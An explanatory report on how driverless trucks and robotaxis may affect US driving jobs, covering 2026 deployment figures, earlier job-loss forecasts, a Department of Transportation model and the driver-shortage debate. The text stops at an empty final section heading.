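# Driverless trucks and taxis: job losses among professional drivers, and whether firms without their own infrastructure can displace incumbents

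## Who drives for a living, what driverless vehicles do today, and who owns what

A driverless vehicle drives itself, with no one on board responsible for the driving, on roads and in conditions that regulators and the operator have approved. The commercial uses furthest along are taxis and trucks. Robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, operate in at least fifteen US cities and in China. Driverless trucks haul sand in the Permian Basin oilfields of Texas and New Mexico, and general freight on a few routes across the southern United States.

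Taxi companies and ride-hailing platforms sell rides. A platform such as Uber or Lyft matches riders with drivers who bring their own cars, and keeps part of the fare. Carriers, the trucking companies that move freight for others, compete with each other and with the railways. Driverless vehicles raise two questions for these industries. The first is whether drivers will lose work, and the second is whether a company that owns little of the infrastructure a transport service needs can take the market from one that owns a lot. The answers depend on who the drivers are, how many driverless vehicles are in use, and who owns what.

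### The drivers

Heavy trucking is by far the larger occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* counts 2,235,100 positions in 2024. The Bureau's survey of employers, reproduced in Office Blues' *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*, counts 2,062,040 in May 2025. The survey leaves out the self-employed, who hold 7% of the jobs, and this explains most of the gap. Subtracting 7% from the 2024 count gives about 2.08 million, so the lower figure doesn't mean that 170,000 jobs were lost.

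Only 40% of these drivers work in the trucking industry. Wholesalers employ 12%, manufacturers 7% and construction firms 6%. Excluding the self-employed, a little over half of all heavy-truck drivers work for employers whose main business is not trucking. If trucking companies switched to driverless trucks, the change would therefore directly affect only a minority of heavy-truck drivers.

The self-employed 7%, roughly 156,000 people, are mostly owner-operators, who buy or lease their trucks. They find customers and do the paperwork as well as drive.

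The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes most tractor-trailer drivers as long-haul but gives no figure. These drivers travel between cities, sometimes across several states, and can be away for days or weeks. Local drivers make shorter trips, such as from a port or warehouse to a customer, and usually sleep at home. Federal limits on working hours affect long-haul drivers most. A driver may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working period, must then take 10 hours off, and may not exceed 60 hours in seven days or 70 in eight. Some companies keep the truck moving by sending two drivers, one of whom sleeps in a berth behind the cab while the other drives. The limits exist because people tire, so driverless trucks offer the largest gain on long-haul routes.

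Official figures show far fewer taxi and ride-hail drivers than truck drivers, but these figures are less reliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Taxi Drivers, Shuttle Drivers, and Chauffeurs* lists 204,200 taxi driver jobs in 2025, including ride-hail drivers, and another 251,500 for shuttle drivers and chauffeurs. Data USA's *Taxi drivers* lists 294,000 for 2024. Such counts easily miss people who drive for an app a few evenings a week, so the number who would notice a fall in ride requests is probably larger than either taxi figure.

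Of the 204,200 drivers, 86% are self-employed, a category that includes the platforms' independent contractors. Taxi and limousine companies employ another 13%. The official median pay, $42,100 a year in May 2025, comes from a survey that omits the self-employed, so it covers only about one driver in seven and is nearly useless here.

The Bureau projects that employment will grow 4% for heavy-truck drivers between 2024 and 2034, and 12% for taxi and ride-hail drivers between 2025 and 2035. It cites rising demand for goods and for rides, and does not list driverless vehicles as a reason for growth or decline.

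### Four ways to lose work

A driver's employment status affects how lost work would show up. When a carrier lays off an employee, the layoff appears in payroll data. An owner-operator who faces cheaper competition keeps the truck and the payments on it, but hauls fewer loads or accepts less for each. A platform driver gets fewer or worse requests from the app without ever being laid off.

"Displacement" of workers can mean fewer jobs, shorter hours, lower earnings or a change in the quality of the work. Hours can fall while the number of workers stays the same. Earnings can fall while hours hold steady if competition lowers pay per mile or per trip, and for drivers who buy their own fuel, what matters is earnings after costs. The work can also get better in some ways and worse in others. A long-haul driver who moves to local runs gets home at night but may earn less, and a taxi driver who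 takes a job cleaning robotaxis gets a steadier schedule but can no longer choose when to work.

Most taxi and ride-hail drivers are self-employed, so hours and earnings are the first things to check for the effects of robotaxis. If robotaxis took a tenth of a city's trips and no driver quit, the number of jobs would stay the same, but the average driver would have a tenth fewer paying trips and spend more of the shift waiting. Job counts are more informative in trucking, where about 93% of jobs are on a payroll.

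### What the vehicles do alone, and the work that remains

Clearance to drive without a person on board covers only a particular area, particular kinds of road and a particular model of vehicle. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest US robotaxi service, reported that it was serving 24 square miles of Las Vegas in October 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg figures that put the service area at 350 square miles in Phoenix and 50 in Dallas. When Waymo opened the Dallas service to everyone in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. When the company adapts its system to a new car, as it did in July with the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it first drives with a specialist on board.

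Services announced as "robotaxis" may still have human safety monitors in their cars. At an earlier point in the rollout of Tesla's service in Austin, only a limited number of cars ran without one, as Levin reported in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. A car with a monitor may be good evidence about the technology, but it saves no labour.

Trucks are harder to automate than taxis. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, points to their long stopping distances and high speeds, which leave less time to react and make mistakes far more dangerous. A truck that breaks down can also block several lanes, and the law requires warning devices such as flares on the road around it, which a human driver would set out. Finding a substitute for this task has been one of the main obstacles to expansion for Aurora, the leading developer of driverless highway trucks.

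The official list of a heavy-truck driver's duties includes, besides driving, securing the cargo with ropes, chains or covers, inspecting the trailer before and after the trip, reporting mechanical faults and keeping the truck clean. Some drivers also load and unload. Taxi drivers help with luggage, operate wheelchair lifts, check the car for problems and clean it. Automating the driving eliminates none of these tasks. Passengers may lift their own bags, but somebody at a depot or terminal has to do most of the rest.

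Companies already employ people to do some of that work. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, mentions the depot staff who vacuum Waymo's cars and plug them in to charge. Fortune (2024) reported that Waymo had hired the fleet-management company Moove to maintain its cars in Phoenix, where it then had about 200. Waymo (2025) announced a 239,000-square-foot plant near Phoenix, run with the car-parts maker Magna, that adds the driving system to finished cars. The plant had created hundreds of jobs by the time of the announcement.

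In remote assistance, a person at a desk helps when a vehicle's software cannot handle a situation. Stumpf describes staff who steer stuck cars from a distance. The term also covers workers who answer a question or suggest a path while the software keeps driving. The kind of help affects how many workers are needed, because a person who steers can attend to only one car at a time, while a person who answers occasional questions can look after many.

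### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September 2026. Las Vegas followed two weeks later as its fifteenth US city, according to *Waymo débarque à Las Vegas avec ses taxis sans conducteur* (Loupia, 2026). The service gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 when it covered ten cities in 2026, according to EVMagz. In October, with fifteen cities open, Stumpf still put the figure at more than 500,000. These round numbers suggest that growth slowed over the summer. Waymo (2026) said in February that it was on track for more than one million rides a week by the end of the year, but that target looks distant.

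California has firmer numbers because companies must report to the state's utilities regulator. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 driverless rides for September, or about 357,000 a week, though nearly half the miles carried no passenger. Herger's higher estimate of about four million rides a month nationwide assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and equally busy cars elsewhere. But the regulator's total covers the whole state, including more than 900 cars in Los Angeles, so the Bay Area can hardly account for 1.4 million of it. Divided among the roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, the state total comes to about 170 rides per car per week. At that rate, the whole fleet would provide about 650,000 rides a week, though cars in newly opened cities are probably less busy than those in California.

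The fleet has about 4,000 cars, two-thirds of them in three places. Herger lists more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Any effect on drivers should therefore appear first in the three places with the most cars, and it will not show up in national averages for some time.

The news site Semafor, citing people familiar with the plan, reported that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Stumpf links the plan to $5 billion that Waymo recently borrowed. Reaching 8,000 would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. At California's current rate of use, 20,000 cars would provide about 3.4 million rides a week.

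Other robotaxi services are much smaller. Zoox has charged for rides in Las Vegas since August 2026, and Loupia reports that Nevada has authorised Tesla and Uber to deploy several thousand more robotaxis there. Outside the United States, Waymo is testing in London and Tokyo and preparing to open in Madrid and in Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028.

Driverless trucking is at a far earlier stage. Kodiak, a developer, gave up on highways for a time and turned to hauling sand for oil drilling. In mid-2026 it had 35 trucks running in the Permian Basin with nobody in the cab. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that the company planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. Kodiak rated its readiness at 93% in August, up from 84% in February. The percentage is the share of the claims and evidence in its own safety case that it considers materially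 complete, and the last items are final engineering tests.

Aurora runs its trucks on highways. By June 2026 they had driven 440,000 miles, and the company had ten driverless routes across the Sun Belt, the band of southern states from Florida to California. Paxton gives these figures but not the number of trucks in service. Production of up to 1,000 new trucks is planned for 2027. Waymo's cars cover more than four million miles a week, so they exceed Aurora's total in less than a day. The Shanghai company Westwell builds autonomous trucks for ports, where the traffic is easier to control.

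Robotaxi fleets are already large enough that they could noticeably affect drivers in a few cities, but the known driverless truck fleets are still too small to have a noticeable effect on the more than two million people who drive trucks for a living.

### Who owns the roads, the vehicles, the depots and the customers

Infrastructure here means the long-lived assets that a transport service needs. The physical assets are roads or tracks, the vehicles that run on them, and depots or terminals for charging, repairing and cleaning vehicles or for handing over and storing freight. The fourth asset is the customer network, which consists of riders who open an app by habit or shippers who have contracts and a history with a carrier. It isn't physical, but it can be just as hard to copy.

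The table shows roughly which of these each kind of firm owns. A truckload carrier moves full trailers from one shipper to one destination, so it has little need for sorting centres. The railway in the table is an American freight railway; in many other countries the state owns the track.

| | Roads or tracks | Vehicles | Depots and terminals | Customer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No | Yes | Some, with contractors doing part of the work | Yes, though Uber's app serves Austin and Atlanta |
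| Uber | No | Few; drivers bring their own | Few | Yes |
| Truckload carrier | No | Yes, plus owner-operators' trucks | Yes | Yes |
| Aurora | No | Few; carriers are to buy most of them | Some | Little; carriers deal with the shippers |
| US freight railway | Yes | Yes, though others own many of the wagons | Yes | Yes |

Of the firms in the table, only the railway owns what its vehicles run on. In that sense Waymo, Uber, Aurora and every carrier are firms "without their own infrastructure", and they can enter a new city or route without building roads or track. The distinction is somewhat useful when the incumbent is a railway, which has to maintain its own track while trucks use public roads, but it doesn't separate Waymo from Uber, since both use the same streets.

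Uber built its business on cars that its drivers bought, insured and repaired, which let it grow quickly with little capital. With no driver to supply the car, Uber has to find a partner to pay for, park and clean driverless vehicles, or start doing so itself. Waymo has much more infrastructure than Uber but a weaker customer base, at least in cities where riders already have another ride-hailing app.

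Of the assets in the table, a truckload carrier lacks only the road. It has trucks, yards and shippers, but not the software to drive the trucks, which the table leaves out. Aurora has the software but little of the rest. It can try to sell the software to carriers, who would stay in business as its customers, or it can buy trucks and approach shippers directly, which would make it a carrier with a carrier's costs. Only the second course would displace firms, meaning that established companies would lose most of their market to a new kind of competitor.

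## The case that most driving jobs will disappear

Running a truck with nobody in the cab saves a driver's wages, whether Aurora sells its software to carriers or hauls the freight itself. People who expect most driving jobs to disappear argue that competition will leave carriers little choice but to use such trucks.

### Why carriers might have to adopt

The fullest version of the argument is in the International Transport Forum's *Managing the Transition to Driverless Road Freight Transport* (2017). The Forum is an intergovernmental think tank linked to the OECD, and road haulage employers, transport unions and vehicle makers helped pay for the study. The Forum put drivers' wages and benefits at about 35% of the cost of each extra mile in the United States, and labour at 35 to 45% of operating costs in Europe. It assumed that a carrier might avoid half of its labour costs, since some human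 work would remain, and that this would cut operating costs by nearly 20%. For long-distance freight, it thought fuel savings and heavier use of each truck could bring the total cut to about 30%.

Driverless trucks could be used more heavily because limits on driving hours wouldn't apply. A 1,000-mile trip at an average of 60 miles an hour takes about 17 hours of driving, but a lone driver must also take a ten-hour break, so the load arrives after about 27 hours. A second driver makes the stop unnecessary but must also be paid. Terry Kramer of UCLA's business school said in CBS News' *How Self-Driving Technology Could Cost Jobs* that an autonomous vehicle "can go 24 hours a day". The Forum thought long-distance carriers might need only half as many trucks, though it expected the trucks to wear out sooner and the savings from needing fewer trucks to be fairly small.

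Competition then spreads the technology. Suppose a load costs $1,000 to haul, of which $350 goes to the driver, and a driverless rival gets the cost down to $700. To match that cost through pay cuts alone, a carrier that keeps its drivers would have to cut the $350 to $50. Nobody would drive for that, so even an owner who wants to keep the drivers must buy driverless trucks or lose the load. The Forum expected competitors to respond quickly to an early adopter. It noted that trucks last only three to ten years, so a carrier could convert its fleet through normal replacement. Industry people it consulted guessed that the equipment would add less than 5% to the cost of building a truck.

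Taxis offer the same incentive. Automation frees the driver's time in a private car, but in a taxi or truck it removes the need for the driver to make the trip at all. William Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, says in *California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback* (Rodríguez, 2026) that a trucking company's biggest problem is usually finding and keeping drivers. Hall expects the technology to create jobs, but a company that struggles to find and keep drivers has another reason to buy trucks that don't need them.

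The argument is weakest on the size of the saving. The 30% is a projection from 2017, and the Forum listed costs that would reduce it, such as new hubs at the edges of cities, extra computer systems, and high prices for driverless trucks while they were scarce. If the saving came to only 10%, the carrier in the example could match its rival by cutting driver pay from $350 to $250. That would be a severe loss for drivers, but many might keep driving. Competition can therefore lower pay well before it eliminates jobs.

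### The forecasts of 2016 and 2017

Four large estimates from this period still circulate. They come from the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), the Forum's study, the Center for Global Policy Solutions' *Stick Shift* (2017), and a 2017 report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines* quotes at length.

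| Forecast | Drivers counted | Jobs lost or affected | Assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 3.7 million US truck, delivery, bus, taxi and ride-hail drivers | 2.2 to 3.1 million "threatened or substantially altered" | "Years or decades" |
| Center for Global Policy Solutions | 4.1 million US truck, delivery, bus and taxi drivers | More than 4 million | A rapid transition, with no date |
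| Goldman Sachs, in FreightWaves | About 4 million US truck, bus and taxi drivers | 300,000 a year at the peak | Peak around 2042 |
| International Transport Forum | 6.4 million heavy-truck drivers needed in the US and Europe in 2030 | 3.4 to 4.4 million | Fast rollout, beginning in 2021 or 2028 |

The White House economists gave each occupation a weight, the share of its jobs that driverless vehicles might replace. School bus drivers also look after children, so their weight was only 0.3 to 0.4. Delivery drivers got 0.2 to 0.6, heavy-truck drivers 0.8 to 1.0, and ride-hail drivers 0.9 to 1.0. The economists warned that the total was not a net figure, because it left out any new jobs. The Journalist's Resource dropped that warning and reported that two to three million drivers "will be replaced" over 15 years.

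The "more than four million" jobs in *Stick Shift* are an unweighted count of everyone working in the occupations the Center chose, 4,121,625 people, including nearly 600,000 bus drivers. The Center said explicitly that it was describing a rapid transition, and it cited companies' most optimistic predictions, that fully autonomous vehicles would be in regular use within three to five years. That would have been 2020 to 2022, and no such transition took place.

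The Forum estimated how many drivers the United States and Europe needed per million truck kilometres, multiplied that by projected traffic, and reduced the result by the share of freight that driverless trucks would carry. It repeated this for four scenarios, which it said were "not probabilistic forecasts". In one, driverless trucks never reach public roads. In another, they arrive slowly from 2030. The job losses in the table come from the two fast scenarios. In one of these, half of all long-distance routes open to driverless trucks in 2021, and in the other, all of them open in 2028. Work Truck's *Autonomous Trucks Could Kill Millions of Jobs by 2030* (2017) reported these losses as a projection that 50 to 70% of truck-driving jobs could become redundant by 2030.

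The 2021 opening didn't happen. Aurora had ten driverless routes in mid-2026, far short of half the network. The 2028 date hasn't arrived yet, but in the Forum's fast scenarios, only 0.9 to 1.3 million truck-driving jobs remain in the United States in 2030. The country had 2.2 million in 2024, so it would have to lose about a million in the next four years, which looks very unlikely with so few driverless trucks in service.

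Goldman Sachs expected most of the losses "several decades out", with a peak of about 25,000 a month some 25 years later, in the 2040s. It assumed modest adoption, with partly and fully autonomous cars making up about 20% of car sales by 2030, according to InvestorPlace's *Truck Drivers Stand to Lose Most From Self-Driving Vehicles*. Yet 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Jobs Will Self-Driving Trucks Eliminate?* (2017) brought the change forward to "the next decade or so". The Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* kept the 25-year timescale but attributed all the losses to trucking, although the bank had also counted bus and taxi drivers.

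The number of heavy-truck drivers, who make up more than half of the White House total, rose 23% from 1,678,280 in May 2015 to 2,062,040 in May 2025, according to the federal survey of employers. Taxi counts can't be compared in the same way because the Bureau of Labor Statistics now lists taxi drivers separately from chauffeurs.

A figure near four million appears in several of these estimates. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted 3.8 million people whose main activity was driving, and RAND's *What Autonomous Vehicles Could Mean for American Workers* (2017) gave nearly 4 million. Both are counts of people who drove for a living, so their agreement is not evidence of how many will lose their jobs.

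### The Teamsters' figure for California

A more recent number comes from Teamsters California, the state body of the Teamsters union. In August 2026 it sued the state over the April rules that opened California to heavy driverless vehicles (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Press accounts put the number of jobs at risk at either 200,000 or 400,000.

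In its complaint against California, Teamsters California argued that driverless trucks might "eventually wipe out" the jobs of over 200,000 people whom companies employ to drive semi-trucks (quoted in Riquelmy, *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*). The union added that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of lighter commercial vehicles, between 10,001 and 25,999 pounds, "could also be impacted" (quoted in Carscoops, *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs*). Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* combined the two groups into 400,000 lost jobs, although the union had claimed only that the second group could be affected. In its press statement, Teamsters California (2026) called driverless trucks an "existential threat" to its members' livelihoods but gave no job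 figure.

The 200,000 is almost certainly a count of every employee in the occupation. California has about 12% of the country's population, and 200,000 is about 10% of the heavy-truck drivers on American payrolls, so the union can't have excluded many drivers as safe. Nor is it a count of Teamsters, who number about 250,000 in the state across several industries. An earlier union figure was larger because it covered more kinds of driver. In the Los Angeles Times' *The future of the $900-billion U.S. trucking industry could be decided* (2023), the Teamsters official Lindsay Dougherty spoke of 500,000 commercial truck drivers in California and said, "If we lose this, we're never getting them back."

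According to the complaint, the state estimated that the rules would eliminate no jobs. That may be about right for the next year or so. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reported that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive permits, and those permits are for testing. But zero is no more believable than 200,000 as a long-run estimate. The union pointed out that driverless-truck companies themselves say they aim to reduce the need for drivers.

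### Counting whole occupations

Critics mainly object that such estimates classify each occupation as either automatable or not, then count everyone in the automatable ones. The White House economists described this problem themselves. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked AI experts to classify occupations by how easily machines could replace them, and concluded that 47% of US jobs were at risk. Researchers at the OECD looked instead at the tasks that make up each job, and put only 9% at risk of complete displacement.

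A weight of 1.0 treats long-haul drivers and drivers who deliver to building sites alike, though the amount of work they do besides driving differs a good deal. The occupation is so large that each ten-percentage-point change in the heavy-truck weight changes the White House total by about 168,000 jobs. The sociologist Steve Viscelli later avoided a single weight by estimating each segment of trucking separately.

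But the criticism doesn't rule out large job losses. Suppose ten drivers each spend a fifth of their time on tasks that a machine can't do. None of the ten jobs is fully automatable, yet the remaining work would fill only two full-time jobs. An employer who can gather that work in one place, such as a depot, will probably do so. The Forum described automation as regrouping the tasks that people still do better. Regrouping is much harder when the tasks are scattered, as when a driver unloads at a different shop every hour, so more of the jobs survive.

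Cheaper freight would also increase the amount of freight, and some of the extra work would go to people. The Forum left this effect out and acknowledged that its figures therefore probably overstated the fall in demand for drivers.

### Wrong about the date or wrong about the direction

People who still hold this view can reply that the forecasters were wrong about the timing more than the direction. Kramer made this argument when the Goldman Sachs report appeared, saying that the change would happen and the question was when. The argument has some merit. In a 2014 survey of 220 conference attendees cited by the Forum, the median respondent expected vehicles to be driving themselves on US freeways by 2020. Aurora's trucks now do so on a few routes, so the respondents correctly predicted the development but expected it several years too early.

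The growth in trucking jobs since 2015 doesn't refute the reply either. Driverless fleets are still so small that the number of jobs reflects demand for freight and is almost no evidence about the effect of automation. For the same reason, no evidence from trucking yet confirms that jobs will fall. The case still rests on the argument from costs and competition, which is a good one if the savings turn out to be anywhere near 30%.

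For drivers, though, when the jobs disappear matters about as much as whether they do. The average American truck driver was 47.5 years old in 2015 and would be about 74 when Goldman Sachs expects job losses to peak, so most of those losing jobs then would have started driving after the bank made its forecast. In the Forum's fast scenarios, more than two million drivers lose their jobs by 2030, even though it assumed that 65 to 80% of potential recruits would avoid the profession once driverless trucks appeared, while in its slow scenario Europe still has a shortage of drivers.

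## The case that driving jobs will shrink slowly and most drivers will be absorbed

Carriers can cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing drivers who retire or change occupation, and this is the main argument of people who expect a slow decline. They also expect driverless trucks to take decades to spread, and think growing demand for freight and the upkeep of driverless fleets will create other work. Finch Fulton, a former US transport official who had joined the driverless-truck company Locomation, told today's drivers in FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks* that "you will probably be able to retire as a trucker".

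### Why driverless trucks might spread slowly

Software that can drive a truck doesn't do the rest of a trucker's job. Gittleman and Monaco, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, pointed out in *Automation Isn’t About to Make Truckers Obsolete* (2019) that a sensor can detect a soft tyre or an unbalanced load, but a person still has to fix it. The bureau's survey of job requirements found that more than 80% of tractor-trailer jobs demand medium or heavy strength, mainly for loading and unloading, according to Land Line's *Research undermines panic of automation displacing trucking jobs*. Gittleman and Monaco found no widespread testing of machines for that work.

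They also thought that far fewer jobs were at risk than the usual figure of three million or more. That figure includes delivery drivers and sales workers who drive, while only 1.7 million people drove heavy trucks in 2016. About a quarter of heavy trucks worked on hauls of more than 200 miles, the kind that developers were trying to automate, so they estimated that about 450,000 drivers were exposed. Monaco put the long-haul total lower, at 300,000 to 400,000, in Fleet Owner's *Fewer drivers risk losing jobs over truck automation, study says* (2019). Neither estimate is precise, because the mileage data come from a 2002 survey of trucks rather than drivers. These figures are good evidence that highway automation alone won't eliminate millions of jobs, but they are less reassuring for long-haul drivers, whose other tasks a carrier can often move to a depot.

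Carriers would also need new ways to repair driverless trucks at the roadside and protect the cargo while the trucks wait. The telephone company AT&T had a similar problem when it replaced the operators who connected calls by hand. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the change took nearly a century because so much of the company's other work depended on the operators. Also, automatic switching was at first profitable only in the larger markets. Driverless trucks could likewise be limited to the busiest routes for years.

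Some cautious forecasts have held up well. A study led by Michigan State University and partly funded by Waymo predicted that automated vehicles wouldn't arrive in significant numbers until the second half of the 2020s, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study* (2018). The researchers expected few truckers to lose their jobs but foresaw losses among taxi drivers. Robotaxis have spread much faster than driverless trucks, so the prospect of slow adoption is less reassuring for taxi drivers.

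In *Autonomous Trucking*, a white paper from the University of California, Davis, D'Agostino and Fuller (2026) expect partial automation, which keeps a driver in the cab, to grow faster than driverless operation. They reviewed the research and interviewed experts about driverless trucks, driver-assistance systems and platooning, in which trucks follow each other closely under electronic control. They concluded that people would have lasting roles with all three technologies, before the trip, in the vehicle and at remote desks. But their conclusion doesn't give the number of jobs, and these roles could last even if the number of people in them fell by 80%. In a companion brief, *Autonomous Trucking Combined with Appropriate Policy Could Increase Job Quality, Road Safety*, D'Agostino (2026) warned that poor policy could lead to job loss without retraining or re-employment.

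### The Department of Transportation's model

*Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking* (Waschik, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Transportation, provides the most detailed support for a slow decline. It uses a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for the whole economy in which firms minimise costs, households spend their incomes, and prices adjust until supply matches demand. The study compares 30-year runs of the model with and without driverless trucks. In the run with them, automation saves labour, fuel and truck time but adds $100,000 to the price of each truck, an amount that falls to $50,000 as adoption grows.

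Ten years after launch, driverless models make up 75% of new long-haul trucks in the fast scenario, 48% in the medium one and 19% in the slow one. The fleet changes more slowly, because carriers keep a long-haul truck for about nine years. The researchers capped automation at 81.4% of the fleet, since hazardous or valuable loads and border crossings might still need a person on board.

The layoff estimates account for the 10.5% of drivers who leave the occupation each year, so carriers lay people off only if their need for drivers falls by more than that in a single year. That never happens in the slow and medium scenarios. In the fast one it happens five years in a row, with about 11,000 layoffs in the worst year, or 1.7% of the long-haul workforce.

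In the study's model, most long-haul jobs would still disappear, mainly through reduced hiring. The model starts with 559,000 long-haul drivers, and at the assumed growth of 1.8% a year the industry would need about 950,000 after 30 years. With 81.4% of that work automated, it would need only about 180,000, a third of the starting number. Hiring would be about 20,000 a year instead of 110,000.

The economy gains in every scenario. In the fast one, GDP is about 0.34% higher by year 30, or $68 billion at the 2019 size of the economy. Depending on the scenario, average pay across all US workers rises by $203 to $267 a year and total employment by 26,400 to 35,100 jobs. Output of trucking companies that haul for others rises by about 4%, far too little to offset the labour saved. In a revised version, *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, Taylor and Waschik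 (2022) raised that gain to about 8% but found that rail output would fall by about 10%. Layoffs of truck drivers still peaked at about 10,000 a year, not counting any railway workers laid off.

The gain in total employment is weak evidence that drivers would find good jobs. The model treats all workers as a single labour market and assumes a given supply of labour, with wages adjusting until demand matches it. In the model, a redundant trucker in rural Nebraska can therefore fill a nursing vacancy in Boston. The study also assumes that automation doesn't affect owner-operators, because the industry data didn't identify them.

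The layoff result depends heavily on the 10.5% exit rate. When Waschik and colleagues halved the growth of the economy and of truck traffic, layoffs in the worst year rose only from 11,300 to 12,300. They didn't report a test with a lower exit rate. Roughly 330,000 drivers would remain by the worst year of the fast scenario, so an exit rate of 8% would mean about 8,000 fewer departures and raise that year's layoffs to nearly 20,000.

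Sensors have since become cheaper, which makes the fast scenario more plausible. *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking*, an October 2025 presentation by one of the study's authors looking back at it, reports that the price of lidar, the laser sensors that many driverless vehicles use, had fallen in passenger cars from $75,000 in 2015 to as little as $500. The presentation also describes a "Great Freight Recession", which could slow adoption because it leaves carriers less money for new trucks, but which also undercuts the assumption of steady growth.

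### How far departures can cover the cuts

Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, considered 294,000 long-haul jobs the most exposed. If carriers eliminated all of them at an even pace over 15 years, they would cut 19,600 jobs a year. If 10.5% of the remaining drivers left each year, 30,870 would leave in the first year, and carriers would still have to hire 11,270 people that year.

The number of drivers who leave each year falls as the workforce shrinks, but carriers still cut 19,600 jobs a year. Once fewer than about 187,000 drivers remain, the 10.5% who leave each year are too few to account for all the cuts, and carriers have to lay off the rest. At the start of the seventh year there are 176,400 drivers, of whom 18,522 leave, so carriers lay off about 1,100. In the final year only about 2,000 leave, and carriers lay off 17,500.

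The result depends on the assumptions. At an exit rate of 8%, departures stop covering the cuts in the third year, when the workforce falls to 245,000. If the cap in the Department of Transportation study applies, 18.6% of the jobs remain and the yearly cuts are smaller.

New local jobs could help even more. If driverless trucks carry trailers between transfer hubs (yards near motorway exits), local drivers will still have to move the trailers between the hubs and customers. Monaco also expected cheaper haulage to increase freight, and with it local jobs. The last row of the table covers a case in which carriers create one local job for every two long-haul jobs they cut, and offer it first to a long-haul driver who would otherwise be laid off.

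| Assumptions | First year with layoffs | Layoffs over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% leave each year | 4 | 113,000 |
| 10.5% leave each year | 7 | 84,000 |
| 10.5% leave, and 18.6% of the jobs remain | 10 | 26,000 |
| 10.5% leave, and there is one new local job for every two long-haul jobs cut | 12 | 19,000 |

If one new local job replaced every long-haul job lost, there would be no layoffs. Waschik and colleagues left new local jobs out of their model. Even so, they argued that short-haul trucking could absorb the drivers, because normal turnover already opens about 134,000 jobs there each year, many times the largest number of layoffs in their results. But those openings may be in the wrong places or pay less than long-haul work.

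The exit rate probably wouldn't stay constant either, because it is an average for all heavy-truck drivers, including recruits who soon quit. If carriers hired fewer recruits, a larger share of drivers would be settled ones, who are likely to stay until they retire, so the rate would fall. This arithmetic also counts a driver who quits because pay has fallen as a normal departure, although automation has plainly left that driver worse off.

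### Is there a shortage of drivers?

If carriers can't fill the jobs they have, driverless trucks might fill vacancies rather than replace working drivers. The American Trucking Associations, the main trade body for carriers, has warned of a driver shortage for decades. It forecast a shortage of 174,000 drivers by 2026, according to Talking Logistics' *Truck Driver Shortage* (2019), and later forecast one of 160,000 by 2028.

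Burks and Monaco, in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, tested the claim on national data and found a fairly tight labour market, with lower unemployment than in some comparable occupations. But people entered and left trucking as wages changed, much as in other manual occupations, so Burks and Monaco saw no reason why higher pay couldn't attract enough drivers. The trade body's chief economist, Bob Costello, replied that the shortage was mostly in long-haul truckload work, which data for the whole occupation can obscure.

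*When Is High Turnover Cheaper?* (Burks, Kildegaard and colleagues, 2023) then examined that segment, which employs about 20% of tractor-trailer drivers. To an economist, a shortage means that pay is too low for enough people to take the job. It can last if the law caps pay or training takes years, but US law doesn't cap truckers' pay, and a course for the licence takes six or seven weeks. A lasting shortage should also raise truckers' pay relative to similar work, but residential construction workers have earned more than long-distance trucking employees for almost all of the time since about 2000.

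They say carriers recruit constantly because drivers keep quitting. A carrier could keep more drivers by paying them more or by sending trucks out of their way to get them home, but replacing them can be cheaper. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) also blames low pay and poor treatment, according to Lockridge's *Labor Department Analysis Questions Driver Shortage* (2019). OOIDA adds in *The Churn* (2025) that truckers' real wages stagnated or fell in the decades after deregulation.

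This account is better supported, and it makes high turnover less reassuring for drivers. Drivers who switch carriers still need driving jobs, so only departures from the occupation reduce the number of people competing for the remaining work. Burks and colleagues also concluded that partly automated trucks could make turnover worse, whereas D'Agostino and Fuller think driver-assistance technology could help carriers keep their drivers.

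The federal restrictions of 2025 and 2026 on commercial licences for many foreign drivers reduce the supply of drivers. Carriers may struggle at first to replace those who lose their licences, but if Burks and colleagues are right, higher pay should draw in new drivers within months. Drivers who keep their licences gain bargaining power and a wider choice of jobs. But higher pay also makes driverless trucks more profitable, so the restrictions could protect the remaining drivers now and speed up automation later.

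### Jobs in looking after the vehicles

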